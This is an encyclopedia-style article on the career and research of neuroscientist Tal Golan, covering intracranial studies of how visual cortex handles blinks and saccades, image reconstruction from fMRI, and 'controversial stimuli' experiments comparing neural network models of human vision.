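# Tal Golan: career and research on human and machine vision

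## Career and collaborators, from Jerusalem to New York and Beersheba

Tal Golan is a cognitive computational neuroscientist at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Beersheba, Israel. Researchers in this field build computer models of mental abilities and test them against people's behavior and brain activity. Golan studies vision. He wants to know which computations turn the light that reaches the eye into a recognized face or object, and how to tell whether a proposed account of those computations is correct. His early papers measured what people notice and how their brains respond. Since about 2019 he has worked mostly on the second question, using artificial neural networks as candidate models of human vision and looking for experiments that can distinguish good models from bad ones.

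### Jerusalem: faces, experts and the visual hierarchy

Golan earned his bachelor's, master's and doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, according to *Dr. Tal Golan*, a Ben-Gurion University new-faculty profile written largely in his own words. His first research was on faces. He started as a research assistant to the psychologist Shlomo Bentin, according to *Tal Golan, Ph.D*, his entry in Neurotree, an online database of academic mentors and students. Neurotree also lists three papers that he and Bentin wrote with others.

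In a 2008 paper, Zion-Golumbic, Golan, Anaki and Bentin used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They reported that activity in the gamma range, the fast end of the EEG spectrum, responds preferentially to human faces. In 2010, Hershler, Golan, Bentin and Hochstein studied behavior and found that people can detect faces across a wide area of the visual field.

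In the 2014 paper, first author Golan and his co-authors asked whether this kind of advantage is limited to faces. Nearly everyone is an expert at telling faces apart, and some people acquire a similar skill with birds or cars. Telling two cars apart (discrimination) is a different task from spotting a car among other things (detection), so skill at one does not necessarily bring skill at the other. They tested this with visual search, in which a person looks for a target among distractors. *Monitoring Processes in Visual Search Enhanced by Professional Experience*, a later study of workers who inspect oranges, cites the paper as evidence that the expert's advantage can extend to detection.

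Another group soon found something similar in more natural conditions. In *Perceptual expertise improves category detection in natural scenes*, Reeder, Stein and Peelen (2015) tested how well 34 self-proclaimed car experts could tell cars apart, then had them look for cars and people in hundreds of photographs. Those who were better at telling cars apart also detected cars more accurately, but they were no better at detecting people, so it is unlikely that they were simply more attentive. Because this is a correlation, it does not show whether learning to tell cars apart improves detection or whether both skills come from years of looking at cars.

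For his doctorate, Golan moved from studying behavior to studying the cortex. He followed a neural computation track at the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences (ELSC), the Hebrew University's brain research center. His advisers were Leon Deouell at ELSC and Rafael Malach at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot. The work depended on the idea of the visual hierarchy, the sequence of cortical areas that process an image, and this idea runs through everything he has done since. Signals from the eyes reach the early areas first, V1 and then V2, where each neuron responds to simple features such as edges in one small part of the scene. Higher areas build on the output of earlier ones, and some of them respond to whole faces or objects, largely regardless of where they appear. The order is only approximate, since later areas also send signals back.

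In *Tal Golan*, an ELSC alumni note, he says he studied how eye movements and blinks change what these areas represent for his doctorate. He combined eye tracking and statistical modeling with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and intracranial recording. fMRI follows changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. In intracranial recording, electrodes placed on or in the brain of patients awaiting epilepsy surgery pick up the activity directly. These recordings require a large team, including the hospital staff who treat the patients. The two main papers, on blinks in 2016 and on rapid eye movements in 2017, have the same thirteen authors, including Deouell and Malach.

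Golan contributed to other projects by his two advisers. With Gerber, Knight and Deouell, he studied how the cortex represents an image that stays in view (2017). He also worked with Malach's group on the patterns that visual cortex produces spontaneously, when there is nothing to see (2015 and 2018).

### New York: neural networks as models of vision

By February 2019 Golan was publishing from Columbia University as a postdoctoral fellow with Nikolaus Kriegeskorte at the Zuckerman Mind Brain Behavior Institute. An ELSC fellowship for training abroad supported him there. Kriegeskorte had joined the institute in 2017, and in an institute profile he describes his laboratory as having "one foot in experiment and the other in theory".

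The first joint publication was a tutorial. Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, set out for biologists what an artificial neural network is and what it might have to do with a brain. The basic component is the unit, a very simplified neuron. It receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function *f*:

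*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The weighted sum compares the inputs with the weights. For inputs of a given overall strength, it is largest when their pattern has the same shape as that of the weights, so a unit responds most to the pattern its weights describe. A common choice for *f* returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

That small nonlinearity makes networks powerful. If units were purely linear, a second layer would compute weighted sums of weighted sums, which are just weighted sums again, so stacking layers would gain nothing. With the nonlinearity, each unit in a middle or "hidden" layer produces a ramp over the space of possible inputs. Its weights set the ramp's direction and steepness, and its bias shifts the ramp back and forth. Several ramps can add up to a bump over one small region of that space, and enough bumps of the right heights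 can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. One hidden layer is enough in principle, but networks with several, called deep networks, usually need fewer units because later layers can reuse features that earlier layers have computed.

Training sets the network's weights. It starts from random values, runs examples through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. An algorithm called backpropagation then works back from the output layer and calculates how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. For a single connection, this is the sending unit's activity multiplied by the sensitivity of the error to the receiving unit's total input. If the sending unit was inactive, the connection's weight had no effect on the output for that example, so that example doesn't change it. Training then adjusts all the weights slightly in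 the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process over many batches of examples.

In Golan's work, such a network becomes a neural network model once a researcher treats it as a hypothesis about how the brain turns an image into a percept or a judgment. Kriegeskorte and Golan place these models between detailed simulations of single neurons and cognitive theories that mention no biology. The models leave out much of the biology, including the spikes that neurons fire, which they replace with numbers. One unit may also excite some of its targets and inhibit others, which breaks Dale's law, the rule that a neuron has the same chemical action at all its synapses. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018), a review that Kriegeskorte co-wrote, adds that it is controversial whether the brain learns by anything like backpropagation. A researcher who proposes a network as a model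 of vision is therefore making a claim mainly about the sequence of transformations between image and percept, and much less about cells or how a child comes to see.

The basic test is to show the network and a person the same images. Researchers can then compare the network's outputs with the person's judgments, or its internal activity with brain activity, layer by layer and area by area. Early results were encouraging. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* reports that deep networks trained only to recognize objects predicted brain responses along the ventral visual stream, the part of the visual hierarchy most involved in recognition, and that their early layers resembled early visual cortex. This resemblance did not come from first fitting the networks to brain data.

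But the flexibility of neural networks also makes this evidence hard to interpret. If a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, then a close match to human answers on one set of images is weak evidence that the network reaches those answers as people do. Quite different networks may match equally well. Golan and fourteen co-authors also argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2023 that it is a mistake to speak of "the" neural network model of vision. In their view, deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of one network refutes only that network. Presumably, the success of one network likewise supports only that network. Golan's main project at Columbia addressed the problem of telling apart models that match human answers equally well by creating "controversial stimuli", images on which rival models disagree.

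The tutorial also covers recurrent networks, in which activity travels in loops as it does in brains. Loops let a network reuse its units at each step, so a small network can carry out a long sequence of steps. Mathematically, a recurrent network that runs for ten steps unfolds into an ordinary network ten layers deep with the same weights in each layer.

### Reconstructing images from brain activity

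While at Columbia in New York, Golan also worked on recovering the image a person saw from the brain activity it caused, the reverse of the usual modeling problem. He co-wrote *From voxels to pixels and back* (Beliy, Hoogi and colleagues, 2019) with five researchers at the Weizmann Institute. One of them, Francesca Strappini, had already published with Golan and Malach on spontaneous activity in visual cortex.

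A network that learns to turn fMRI scans into pictures needs many pairs of a picture and the brain's response to it, and nobody can lie in a scanner long enough to supply them. One of the two public datasets the team used has only 1,200 training images, each with a single recording. So the team trained two networks, an encoder *E* that predicts the fMRI response to an image and a decoder *D* that produces an image from a response. They trained the encoder first, on the real pairs, and then froze it while the decoder learned. Joining the networks let the team also train on unpaired data. Any photograph *s* can go through the encoder and then the decoder, and the result, *D*(*E*(*s*)), should look like *s*. This let the team add 50,000 photographs that no one had viewed in a scanner. Any brain response *r* can go through the decoder and then the encoder, and *E*(*D*(*r*)) should match *r*.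 This let them train on the brain responses they were going to decode, without the images behind those responses.

The second loop gave the largest improvement. The team scored the results by how often a reconstruction correlated better with the true image than with one, four or nine randomly chosen others. On both datasets, the method was competitive with the leading ones of the time. However, a decoder that adapts to its test responses needs them during training, so the best results apply to a batch of recordings that has already been collected, which is easier to decode than a new recording as it arrives. Training took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, so retraining for each new batch would be practical. A successful reconstruction is also weak evidence of how the brain computes, because the decoder does not have to work as the brain does. A bibliography under the name *Tal Golan*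 lists a 2022 sequel in *NeuroImage* that adds classification of what the image shows.

### Grants and fellowships at Columbia

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the controversial stimuli project through a dedicated grant, "Testing the limits of deep neural network models of human vision with optimized stimuli", which the Kriegeskorte Lab (2020) announced on July 15, 2020. Columbia University dates the award from July 1, 2020 to June 30, 2023 and names Kriegeskorte as principal investigator, so the grant was the laboratory's and not Golan's personally. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020), the project's first major paper, lists the award number, 1948004, in its acknowledgments.

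According to the award's abstract, reproduced in the grant database Grantome, the laboratory planned to follow an initial behavioral experiment with a series of fMRI experiments, each on a different aspect of how networks model the visual brain. One aspect was the contrast between discriminative models, which learn only to map images to labels, and generative models, which learn how the images themselves are distributed. The laboratory also promised to share its stimuli, data and algorithms.

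A year later, Golan received funding in his own name, a Revson Senior Fellowship in Biomedical Sciences for his project on the limits of deep networks as models of biological vision. The Kriegeskorte Lab reported the award on July 30, 2021 (*New Lab Fellowship*, 2021).

### Beersheba: an independent laboratory

Golan joined Ben-Gurion University in the 2023–2024 academic year. The university's profile places him among that year's new faculty, and Neurotree dates his affiliation from 2023. He is a senior lecturer, according to the ELSC alumni note.

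Golan's department is less clear. The alumni note, the new-faculty profile and a directory of brain researchers at Ben-Gurion University all name the Department of Cognitive and Brain Sciences. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025), the laboratory's paper on whether the best-fitting model is the right one, instead lists three other affiliations: the Department of Industrial Engineering and Management, the Data Science Research Center, and the School of Brain Sciences and Cognition. Golan may have changed departments after arriving, which the paper's later date than the new-faculty profile supports. But a joint appointment could also explain the different affiliations, and the directory and alumni note have no dates that would settle the question.

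The Israel Science Foundation has funded the new laboratory. Avitan and Golan acknowledge its grant 534/24, awarded to Golan. Ben-Gurion University's research portal also lists a project with the same funder, *Establishing a Computational Visual Cognition Lab*, that began on January 1, 2024. The project is almost certainly Golan's, although the portal garbles the investigator's name and files the project under an institute for the study of Israel and Zionism. The entry has no grant number, so it may or may not refer to the same award.

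In the new-faculty profile, Golan says he chose the university because its brain sciences school brings him close to colleagues in both cognition and machine learning. He considers what a baby's brain is trying to learn as it develops to be a central question in both fields. One answer, which he traces to the 19th century, is that the brain builds a generative model, an internal account of the things in the world that cause its sensations, and perhaps also predicts what those things will do next. In his view, researchers are only now beginning to be able to build machines that work this way and compare them with people.

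## How the visual cortex handles blinks and eye movements

People blink spontaneously about a thousand times an hour, and each blink covers the pupil for 100 to 150 milliseconds, so their eyes are shut for three or four percent of waking life. They notice almost none of this, but they do notice when the lights go off for as long as a blink. In his doctoral research, Golan investigated what the brain does differently in the two cases.

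In 1980, Volkmann, Riggs and Moore shone light into the eye through the roof of the mouth, where the eyelid could not block it. Around the time of a blink, people became up to five times worse at noticing changes in that light, according to the review *The perceptual consequences and neurophysiology of eye blinks* (Willett, Maenner and Mayo, 2023). So the brain becomes less sensitive during a blink, apart from any effect of the eyelid blocking light. This still doesn't explain why the scene seems to continue, because turning off the lights also reduces activity in the visual cortex, yet people easily notice the darkness.

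### Filling-in or suppression

One explanation is "filling-in", in which the brain maintains its representation of the scene during a blink but not during an external interruption. If so, neurons that represent a face should stay active while the eyelid hides it, but stop responding during a gap, a brief blank frame that interrupts the picture.

The other explanation is suppression. When a picture vanishes and comes back, it sets off short bursts of activity, called transients, which may be what people notice. If the brain suppresses these bursts during blinks, the burst at the picture's return should be weak or missing after a blink but present after a gap.

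Testing this requires precise timing, because the two predictions concern moments a fraction of a second apart. fMRI is too slow and would blend a dip in activity with the burst that follows, so the two could cancel out. Intracranial recording is fast enough, and its electrodes, one or two millimeters across, also show where the activity comes from. But doctors place the electrodes to find the source of a patient's seizures, so each patient's recordings cover a different and incomplete set of visual areas.

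An electrode of this size picks up the combined voltage of many cells, so it cannot isolate one neuron's spikes. However, earlier studies had found that signal strength between about 70 and 150 Hz follows the average firing rate of nearby cells. Golan's analysis split this range into eight bands, divided the amplitude of each band by that band's own average, and then averaged the eight results. Without the division, the lower frequencies would dominate the final average because brain voltages are stronger there.

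### Blinks against blank frames

Golan, Davidesco and colleagues (2016) reported the blink experiment in *Human intracranial recordings link suppressed transients rather than 'filling-in' to perceptual continuity*. Fourteen patients looked at photographs of faces, houses, tools, patterns and animals, shown one per second without pauses, and clicked a mouse whenever they saw an animal. Some pictures went blank for roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds. Most of the patients' blinks were spontaneous, but in some blocks ten of them blinked on instruction about once a second. Of 1,585 electrodes, 143 responded strongly to the pictures, and 19 of those responded more to faces than to anything else.

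A blink in the middle of a picture is awkward to analyze, because the response to the picture is still changing when the response to the blink begins. The team separated the two by regression, treating the activity at time *t* as a sum of overlapping responses:

activity(*t*) = Σ *β*ₖ(*τ*) · *x*ₖ(*t* − *τ*) + error

Here *x*ₖ is 1 when an event of type *k* happens (a new face, a blink, a gap) and 0 otherwise. *β*ₖ(*τ*) is the event's contribution after a delay *τ*, and the sum runs over all event types and delays. The regression finds the values of *β*, one for every 4 milliseconds, that best reproduce the whole recording. It can separate a blink's contribution from a picture's because blinks came at different times after the picture appeared. In the peer reviews that eLife published with the paper, one reviewer worried that the solution might be unstable. The team answered that a simpler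 method, subtracting the average response to uninterrupted pictures, gave very similar curves.

V1 and V2 responded similarly to blinks and gaps, with activity dipping when the picture disappeared and rising above its usual level when the picture returned. In higher areas, this overshoot persisted after gaps but faded after blinks. It was significantly larger after gaps than after spontaneous blinks at 51 of the 143 electrodes, including 10 of the 19 face-selective electrodes and 18 of the 30 at other high-level sites, but none of the 17 in V1. No electrode showed the reverse. Deliberate blinks, which people notice but experience as shorter and less dark than they are, gave a similar but weaker result.

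Filling-in should have made the dip in activity deeper for gaps than for blinks, but no electrode showed this. At 26 electrodes, half of them in V1 and V2, the dip was deeper for spontaneous blinks. Gaps early in a trial produced dips of about the same size as late ones. The predicted difference is therefore unlikely to have been hidden by the fading of activity in higher areas, which happens within a few hundred milliseconds of a picture's appearance and could have left little room for a later dip.

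Activity in the higher areas hardly dropped even during gaps, which patients could plainly see, so there was little missing activity to fill in. Activity there also declined while a picture stayed on the screen, yet a picture doesn't seem to fade within a second. Golan and colleagues therefore suggest that people may not experience a drop in activity as a disappearance, and that bursts of activity matter more. In two patients, electrodes in higher areas on the upper side of the visual cortex registered a burst when a gap removed the picture, but not when a blink did. The team proposes that such bursts produce the impression of a flicker, though the evidence from two patients is tentative.

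### Were the blinks and gaps comparable?

At the bedside, the team could not replay each patient's own blinks as gaps. The blinks and gaps therefore differed in length, timing, darkness and how abruptly they began, and any of these differences might have affected the response. To check this, the team compared subsets of blinks and gaps matched in duration, to within 15 milliseconds for each pair, and other subsets matched in timing. In the higher areas, the overshoot was still larger after gaps than after blinks. In nine patients, half of the gaps were gray instead of black, which changed the screen much less, and in seven patients, half of the gaps faded in and out. Neither change made a qualitative difference.

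The similar responses in V1 and V2 are a further check, since these areas are the most sensitive to the physical details of an image. The match was not perfect, because the dips there were deeper for blinks. If blinks disturbed the early areas more, one would expect higher visual areas to respond more strongly when the picture returned, but they responded more weakly.

The evidence against filling-in is fairly strong, at least for filling-in by sustained firing in the areas the electrodes covered. During peer review, the team added an explicit prediction for filling-in to the paper, and the data contradicted it. A memory of the scene could still exist in a form that high-frequency activity does not reflect. The evidence for suppression is more indirect, because the team inferred it from the missing overshoot. One eLife reviewer said that confirming suppression would require a neural signal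 that marks the blink itself and does not respond to pictures. The team found no such signal, perhaps because it arises below the cortex, where there were no electrodes.

Adaptation is another possible explanation. Neurons respond less and less to a picture that stays the same, and a gap may reset them while a blink does not. One could test this by swapping the picture during a blink. If the new picture set off a full overshoot, adaptation would be the better explanation. The 2016 experiment did not include this test.

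### Eye movements

The eyes also jump to a new position several times a second. These jumps, called saccades, sweep the image across the retina, yet the world seems to stay still. In *Increasing suppression of saccade-related transients along the human visual hierarchy*, Golan, Davidesco and colleagues (2017) asked whether the cortex handles saccades the way it handles blinks.

The team used parts of the same recording sessions that the first paper had left out. In these blocks, the patients stared at a red dot while the picture jumped sideways by 1.3 or 3.7 degrees of visual angle. They compared these shifts with saccades of 1.3 to 3.7 degrees that the patients made while looking around freely. The pictures were 15.8 degrees wide, so neither kind of movement brought a new object into view. The data came from 115 visually responsive electrodes in twelve patients. Eleven had been in the blink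 study, so the study extends the earlier result to a second kind of event but is not an independent replication.

At 36 electrodes the response to an image shift was significantly larger than the response to a saccade, and the reverse never happened. Set out by area, the two studies look similar (VO is a region on the underside of the brain, beyond V4):

| Area | Larger response to gap than to blink | Larger response to image shift than to saccade |
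|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| V2 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 11 |
| V3 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 12 |
| V4 | 2 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| VO | 4 of 8 | 2 of 6 |
| Face-selective | 10 of 19 | 6 of 15 |
| Other high-level | 18 of 30 | 10 of 18 |
| All electrodes, including some outside these areas | 51 of 143 | 36 of 115 |

Higher visual areas responded when the picture moved by itself, but not during saccades. Neurons in these areas have wide receptive fields, so they respond to objects across a large part of the visual field and might be insensitive to small movements. But the response to the moving picture shows that wide receptive fields alone can't explain the lack of response during saccades.

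To compare the two effects, Golan and colleagues computed a suppression index for each electrode:

suppression index = (gap − blink) / (gap + blink)

"Gap" and "blink" are the sizes of the response when the picture returns after a gap and after a blink. If an electrode gives 8 units after a gap and 2 after a blink, the index is 6/10, or 0.6. Equal responses give 0, and no response to blinks gives 1. The index can exceed 1 when activity falls below its normal level after a blink. For example, responses of 8 and −1 give 9/7, or about 1.3. Dividing by the sum keeps electrodes that respond strongly to everything from dominating the comparison. The index for saccades is calculated the same way, with the image shift in place of the gap.

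Areas with a high index for blinks tended to have a high index for saccades, with a correlation of 0.95 across six of the seven areas. The outlier, V4, showed more suppression during saccades than the trend would predict, but it had only six electrodes. Because excluding an outlier inflates a correlation, the team applied the same exclusion to shuffled data, and the result was still significant (*p* = 0.011).

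The two effects also tended to occur at the same electrodes. The Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between two sets, was 0.58, about what two sets of 30 electrodes would have if they shared 17. The overlap was far greater than expected by chance, but the test for chance shuffled electrodes across the whole visual cortex. Both effects are more common in higher areas, which would produce some overlap even if they had separate mechanisms.

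A single mechanism is still plausible, because the eyes rotate slightly during every blink. A reviewer of the 2017 paper suggested that one pathway serves both blinks and saccades, inherited from aquatic ancestors that pulled back their eyes for protection long before eyelids evolved. Golan and colleagues added the idea to their discussion. Willett and colleagues are more doubtful, noting that the motor signals for blinks and saccades probably come from different parts of the brainstem and that saccades, unlike blinks, distort the perceived positions of objects.

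### Could the retina be responsible?

The 2017 comparison also had a weakness, because a saccade briefly blurs the entire visual field and a picture that jumps on a screen does not. Golan and colleagues argued, much as they had for blinks, that a difference beginning in the retina should be clearest in early visual areas and weaker in higher ones. They found the opposite.

Three years later, Idrees, Baumann and colleagues (2020) reported more evidence for the retinal explanation in *Perceptual saccadic suppression starts in the retina*. They asked people to locate brief flashes while making saccades across a textured background. People missed many flashes around the time of a saccade, and this suppression was stronger and lasted longer over coarse textures than over fine ones, although the eye movements were the same. The team then moved similar textures across isolated mouse and pig retinas,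 which received no motor commands. The retinas' output cells responded much less to a flash that followed the movement, especially with coarse textures. People also missed flashes when they kept their eyes still and the texture moved, and the suppression lasted longer than with real saccades. Idrees and colleagues conclude that motor signals may shorten the suppression rather than cause it.

These results are less contradictory than they seem. Idrees and colleagues measured the response to a flash added around the time of the movement, while Golan's team measured the response to the movement itself. In the isolated retinas, most cells (83 percent in mice and 73 percent in pigs) responded to the movement. Something later in the visual pathway must keep people from seeing it, and Idrees and colleagues leave open what that is. Also, the picture moved across the retina in both of Golan's conditions,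 so suppression caused by any image movement should have affected both.

Still, the argument from early areas is not conclusive. The 2016 paper describes responses in higher areas as close to all-or-none. If so, a difference too small to detect in V1 could determine whether a face-selective area responds at all. A stronger test would imitate a saccade more faithfully, for instance with a rotating mirror that moves the whole scene.

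Recent animal work suggests that visual and motor signals both contribute. Bucklaew, Coop and Mitchell (2026), in *Neural subpopulations in marmoset area MT/MTC detect and discount saccade-related retinal motion*, recorded from motion-sensitive areas in marmoset monkeys. Some neurons kept the same preferred direction for saccades even in complete darkness, which points to a motor signal, but they also responded to simulated saccades. Others responded strongly to simulated saccades and hardly at all to real ones, as Golan's team had seen in higher areas of the human brain. A candidate for the kind of source signal that the human recordings lacked comes from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. *A thalamic hub-and-spoke network enables visual perception during action by coordinating visuomotor dynamics* (2025) reports that nerve endings from one thalamic nucleus respond mainly to real saccades,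 whereas those from the retina respond alike to real and simulated ones.

### Reception in research on blinking

Researchers who study blinking have not settled on one explanation. A behavioral study that Jarrett (2016) reported on for the British Psychological Society also found no support for filling-in, in this case by a perceptual memory of the scene. *Neuronal correlates of eyeblinks are an expression of primary consciousness phenomena* (2023) lists suppression and a remembered image as alternative or complementary explanations, while *Blinks are strategically coupled with head movements in unconstrained natural gaze behavior* (2026) says internal suppression seems to be the critical factor.

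Willett and colleagues also see preliminary support for both hypotheses and think the brain may use both mechanisms. As evidence for filling-in, they cite fMRI studies that found increased activity around blinks in parieto-occipital cortex, toward the upper back of the brain, where Golan's team had few electrodes. They do not cite the 2016 paper, so their conclusion leaves out the most direct test of filling-in against suppression.

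## Controversial stimuli: testing models where they disagree

Networks trained on the same labeled images mostly agree about new images of the same kind. If two networks each label 99 percent of test digits correctly, they can disagree on at most 2 percent. Showing ordinary digits to people and networks therefore reveals little about which network recognizes digits the way people do.

A more accurate model isn't necessarily more like human vision. Golan and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. That network could be more accurate than one that relies on the animals' appearance, yet less like human vision. The difference would only show on images unlike the training images. In the 2020 study, Golan,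 Raju and Kriegeskorte created such images by searching for ones on which two models disagree.

### How to make two models disagree

The procedure takes two models, A and B, and two classes, *a* and *b*, such as the digits 7 and 3. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels until A detects a 7 but no 3, while B detects a 3 but no 7. A score tracks the progress:

score = min{pA(*a*), 1 − pA(*b*), pB(*b*), 1 − pB(*a*)}

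Here pA(*a*) is the probability model A assigns to the image containing class *a*. Suppose A gives 0.90 to the 7 and 0.05 to the 3, while B gives 0.85 to the 3 and 0.10 to the 7. The four terms are 0.90, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.90, so the score is 0.85, above the team's threshold of 0.75. If both models instead give 0.90 to the 7 and 0.05 to the 3, the terms are 0.90, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.10, and the score is 0.05.

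The score needs all four terms because the models, like people, could detect several digits in one image. If both models gave 0.90 to both digits, they would agree completely, but a score based only on pA(*a*) and pB(*b*) would be 0.90. The other two terms lower it to 0.10.

A program raises the score by estimating how a small change to each pixel would affect it, adjusting the image in the direction that helps most, and repeating. One image took 373 steps. If the score stayed below 0.85, the program started again from new noise, up to five times. The search can fail, for instance when both models associate exactly the same images with the two digits. Starting from noise helps because any recognizable shape in the final image must come from the models, not from a picture the experimenters chose.

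Controversial stimuli are related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give a wrong answer, often by a change too small for people to notice. Making an adversarial example requires knowing the right answer. Engineers usually assume that a small change doesn't change the right answer, but a larger one may make a 3 look like an 8. Researchers don't need this assumption to make a controversial stimulus, because if two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, and they can ask people afterwards which. Every controversial stimulus is therefore an adversarial example for at least one of its two models, but an adversarial example that fools both models in the same way is not controversial.

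### Experiment 1: handwritten digits

The team compared nine models trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The models' error rates on ordinary test digits ranged from 0.24 to 3.21 percent. Most were discriminative models, which can label an image using only the features that separate, for example, a 7 from the other digits. They may also detect those features in noise.

Two were generative models, which compare how probable a new image would be as a 0, a 1 and so on. The simpler, a Gaussian kernel density estimator (KDE), measures how close an image's pixels are to those of the training examples. The other, analysis by synthesis (ABS), has a separate network for each digit that generates images from a short code. To recognize an image, it searches for the codes that best explain it. Another model, based on the Capsule Network design, redraws the image as each of the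 ten digits and checks which version fits best.

The nine models form 36 pairs. The team selected 20 controversial images per pair, 720 in total, and added 100 ordinary test digits. Thirty people rated how likely it was that each of the ten digits was present in each image, from 0 to 100 percent. They could give high ratings to several digits or to none. A model's result is the correlation between its probabilities and one person's ratings, averaged over the 30 people:

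| Digit model | All images | Controversial | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS (generative) | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| Capsule Network with redrawing | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.912 |
| Gaussian KDE (generative) | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| Adversarially trained, total change limited | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| Small VGG, also trained on non-digits | 0.592 | 0.498 | 0.918 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.567 | 0.490 | 0.921 |
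| Capsule Network | 0.541 | 0.439 | 0.921 |
| Adversarially trained, change per pixel limited | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| Small VGG | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.919 |

"Small VGG" is a conventional feedforward network. Adversarially trained models are discriminative models that practiced on adversarial examples with the correct labels.

When the program made images on which two standard discriminative models disagreed, people usually couldn't recognize anything in them, although one model confidently detected a 7 and the other a 3. When a discriminative model disagreed with a generative one, the image almost always looked to people like the digit the generative model detected.

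No model could reach a correlation of 1, because people disagree with one another. The noise ceiling is the best result one can expect given that disagreement. The team estimated its lower bound by predicting each person's ratings from the average of everyone else's. The upper bound is the highest average correlation that any single set of predictions could achieve. All nine models fell significantly below the lower bound, so even ABS failed to predict some of the pattern that people's ratings share.

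Golan and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the success of ABS. ABS has ten networks where the other models have one, but splitting a discriminative model into ten networks did not make its controversial images more recognizable. Classifiers that used features from a network trained on natural photographs did not match ABS either. The team judged both results by looking at the new images, without collecting more ratings.

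On ordinary digits (the last column of the table), ABS scored 0.779, well below the seven non-generative models, which scored between 0.887 and 0.921. ABS came first overall because 88 percent of the images were controversial. When the team resampled the data with different proportions, ABS kept its lead only if controversial images made up the vast majority.

### Experiment 2: small photographs

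Digits are simple, and people write them by hand, so they may be a special case. The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny color photographs in ten categories such as cats, horses and trucks. Two groups of 30 people took part. Each group saw its own set of 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones, and the two groups' results were nearly identical.

ABS reportedly does not work well on such photographs, so the team included a hybrid, the Joint Energy Model (JEM). An ordinary classifier computes a score *f*(*x*, *y*) for each category *y* of an image *x*, and only the differences between the scores matter. JEM also uses their overall level, as an estimate of how probable the image itself is:

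log *p*(*x*) = log Σ exp *f*(*x*, *y*) + constant

The sum is over the categories. One network therefore learns both to classify images and to recognize what real photographs look like. The tested version also adjusted its input in 20 small steps toward a more probable image.

| Photograph model | All images | Controversial | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM (hybrid) | 0.434 | 0.351 | 0.827 |
| Adversarially trained, change per pixel limited | 0.387 | 0.340 | 0.696 |
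| Adversarially trained, total change limited | 0.373 | 0.337 | 0.622 |
| VGG-16, first trained on a larger photo collection | 0.302 | 0.166 | 0.894 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.274 | 0.208 | 0.812 |
| Wide-ResNet | 0.268 | 0.162 | 0.795 |
| Gaussian KDE (generative) | 0.114 | 0.080 | 0.133 |

JEM was significantly better than every other model overall, but it too stayed below the noise ceiling. On controversial images, its correlation was more than twice that of Wide-ResNet, which has the same architecture but not the generative training or the 20 steps.

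### Does human vision use a generative model?

In 2020, Golan and his co-authors suggested that human recognition, like the winning models, may include elements of generative inference. Golan is similarly tentative about generative models in the Ben-Gurion University profile. Kriegeskorte made a stronger claim in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), an interview about a review he wrote with Golan and Heiko Schütt. He says their work showed that generative computations "play an important role in visual recognition". In his view, fast discriminative processing provides a rough guess, and generative computations let people learn more from less data.

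The 2020 results support the more cautious version. They are strong evidence against standard discriminative networks as complete models of human recognition, and the comparison with Wide-ResNet suggests that JEM's generative components help. But the adversarially trained networks are purely discriminative, and they did not differ significantly from JEM on controversial photographs. The better models may share a resistance to misleading changes in an image, and generative training is only one way to achieve that. Being generative is also not enough, since the Gaussian KDE came last on photographs. Neither experiment measured how much data people need to learn a category, so the results do not test that part of Kriegeskorte's view.

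### Judging how different two faces are

A cleaner test keeps the architecture the same and changes only what the networks learn. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) did this in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, training six VGG-16 networks on different tasks, including identifying faces, categorizing objects and reproducing images. One network learned "inverse rendering", which meant recovering the settings, such as shape and lighting, used to produce a picture of a computer-generated face. This is close to the generative idea, because the network works back from an image to its causes.

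The task was to judge how different two faces look. A network's prediction is the difference between its internal responses to the two faces, so there are no class labels to set against each other. The team turned to Bayesian experimental design, which the 2020 paper had described as the ideal approach but too difficult to apply there. It prefers stimuli that should tell the researcher most about which model *M* produced the responses:

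expected gain = H(*M*) − E[H(*M* | responses)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E is the average over possible responses. With two equally plausible models, H(*M*) is 1 bit. The expected information gain from a set of faces ranges from zero, when both models predict the same judgments, to 1 bit, when the responses would identify the right model with certainty.

The inverse-rendering network matched people's judgments best, but the test favored it because the faces came from the same kind of generator it had learned to invert.

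A follow-up removed that advantage. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) tested 864 people on three kinds of faces: computer-generated faces seen from the front, the same kind of faces turned to various angles, and photorealistic faces from an image generator. On each trial, a participant arranged six pairs of faces by how different the faces in each pair looked. The team compared that order with each network's.

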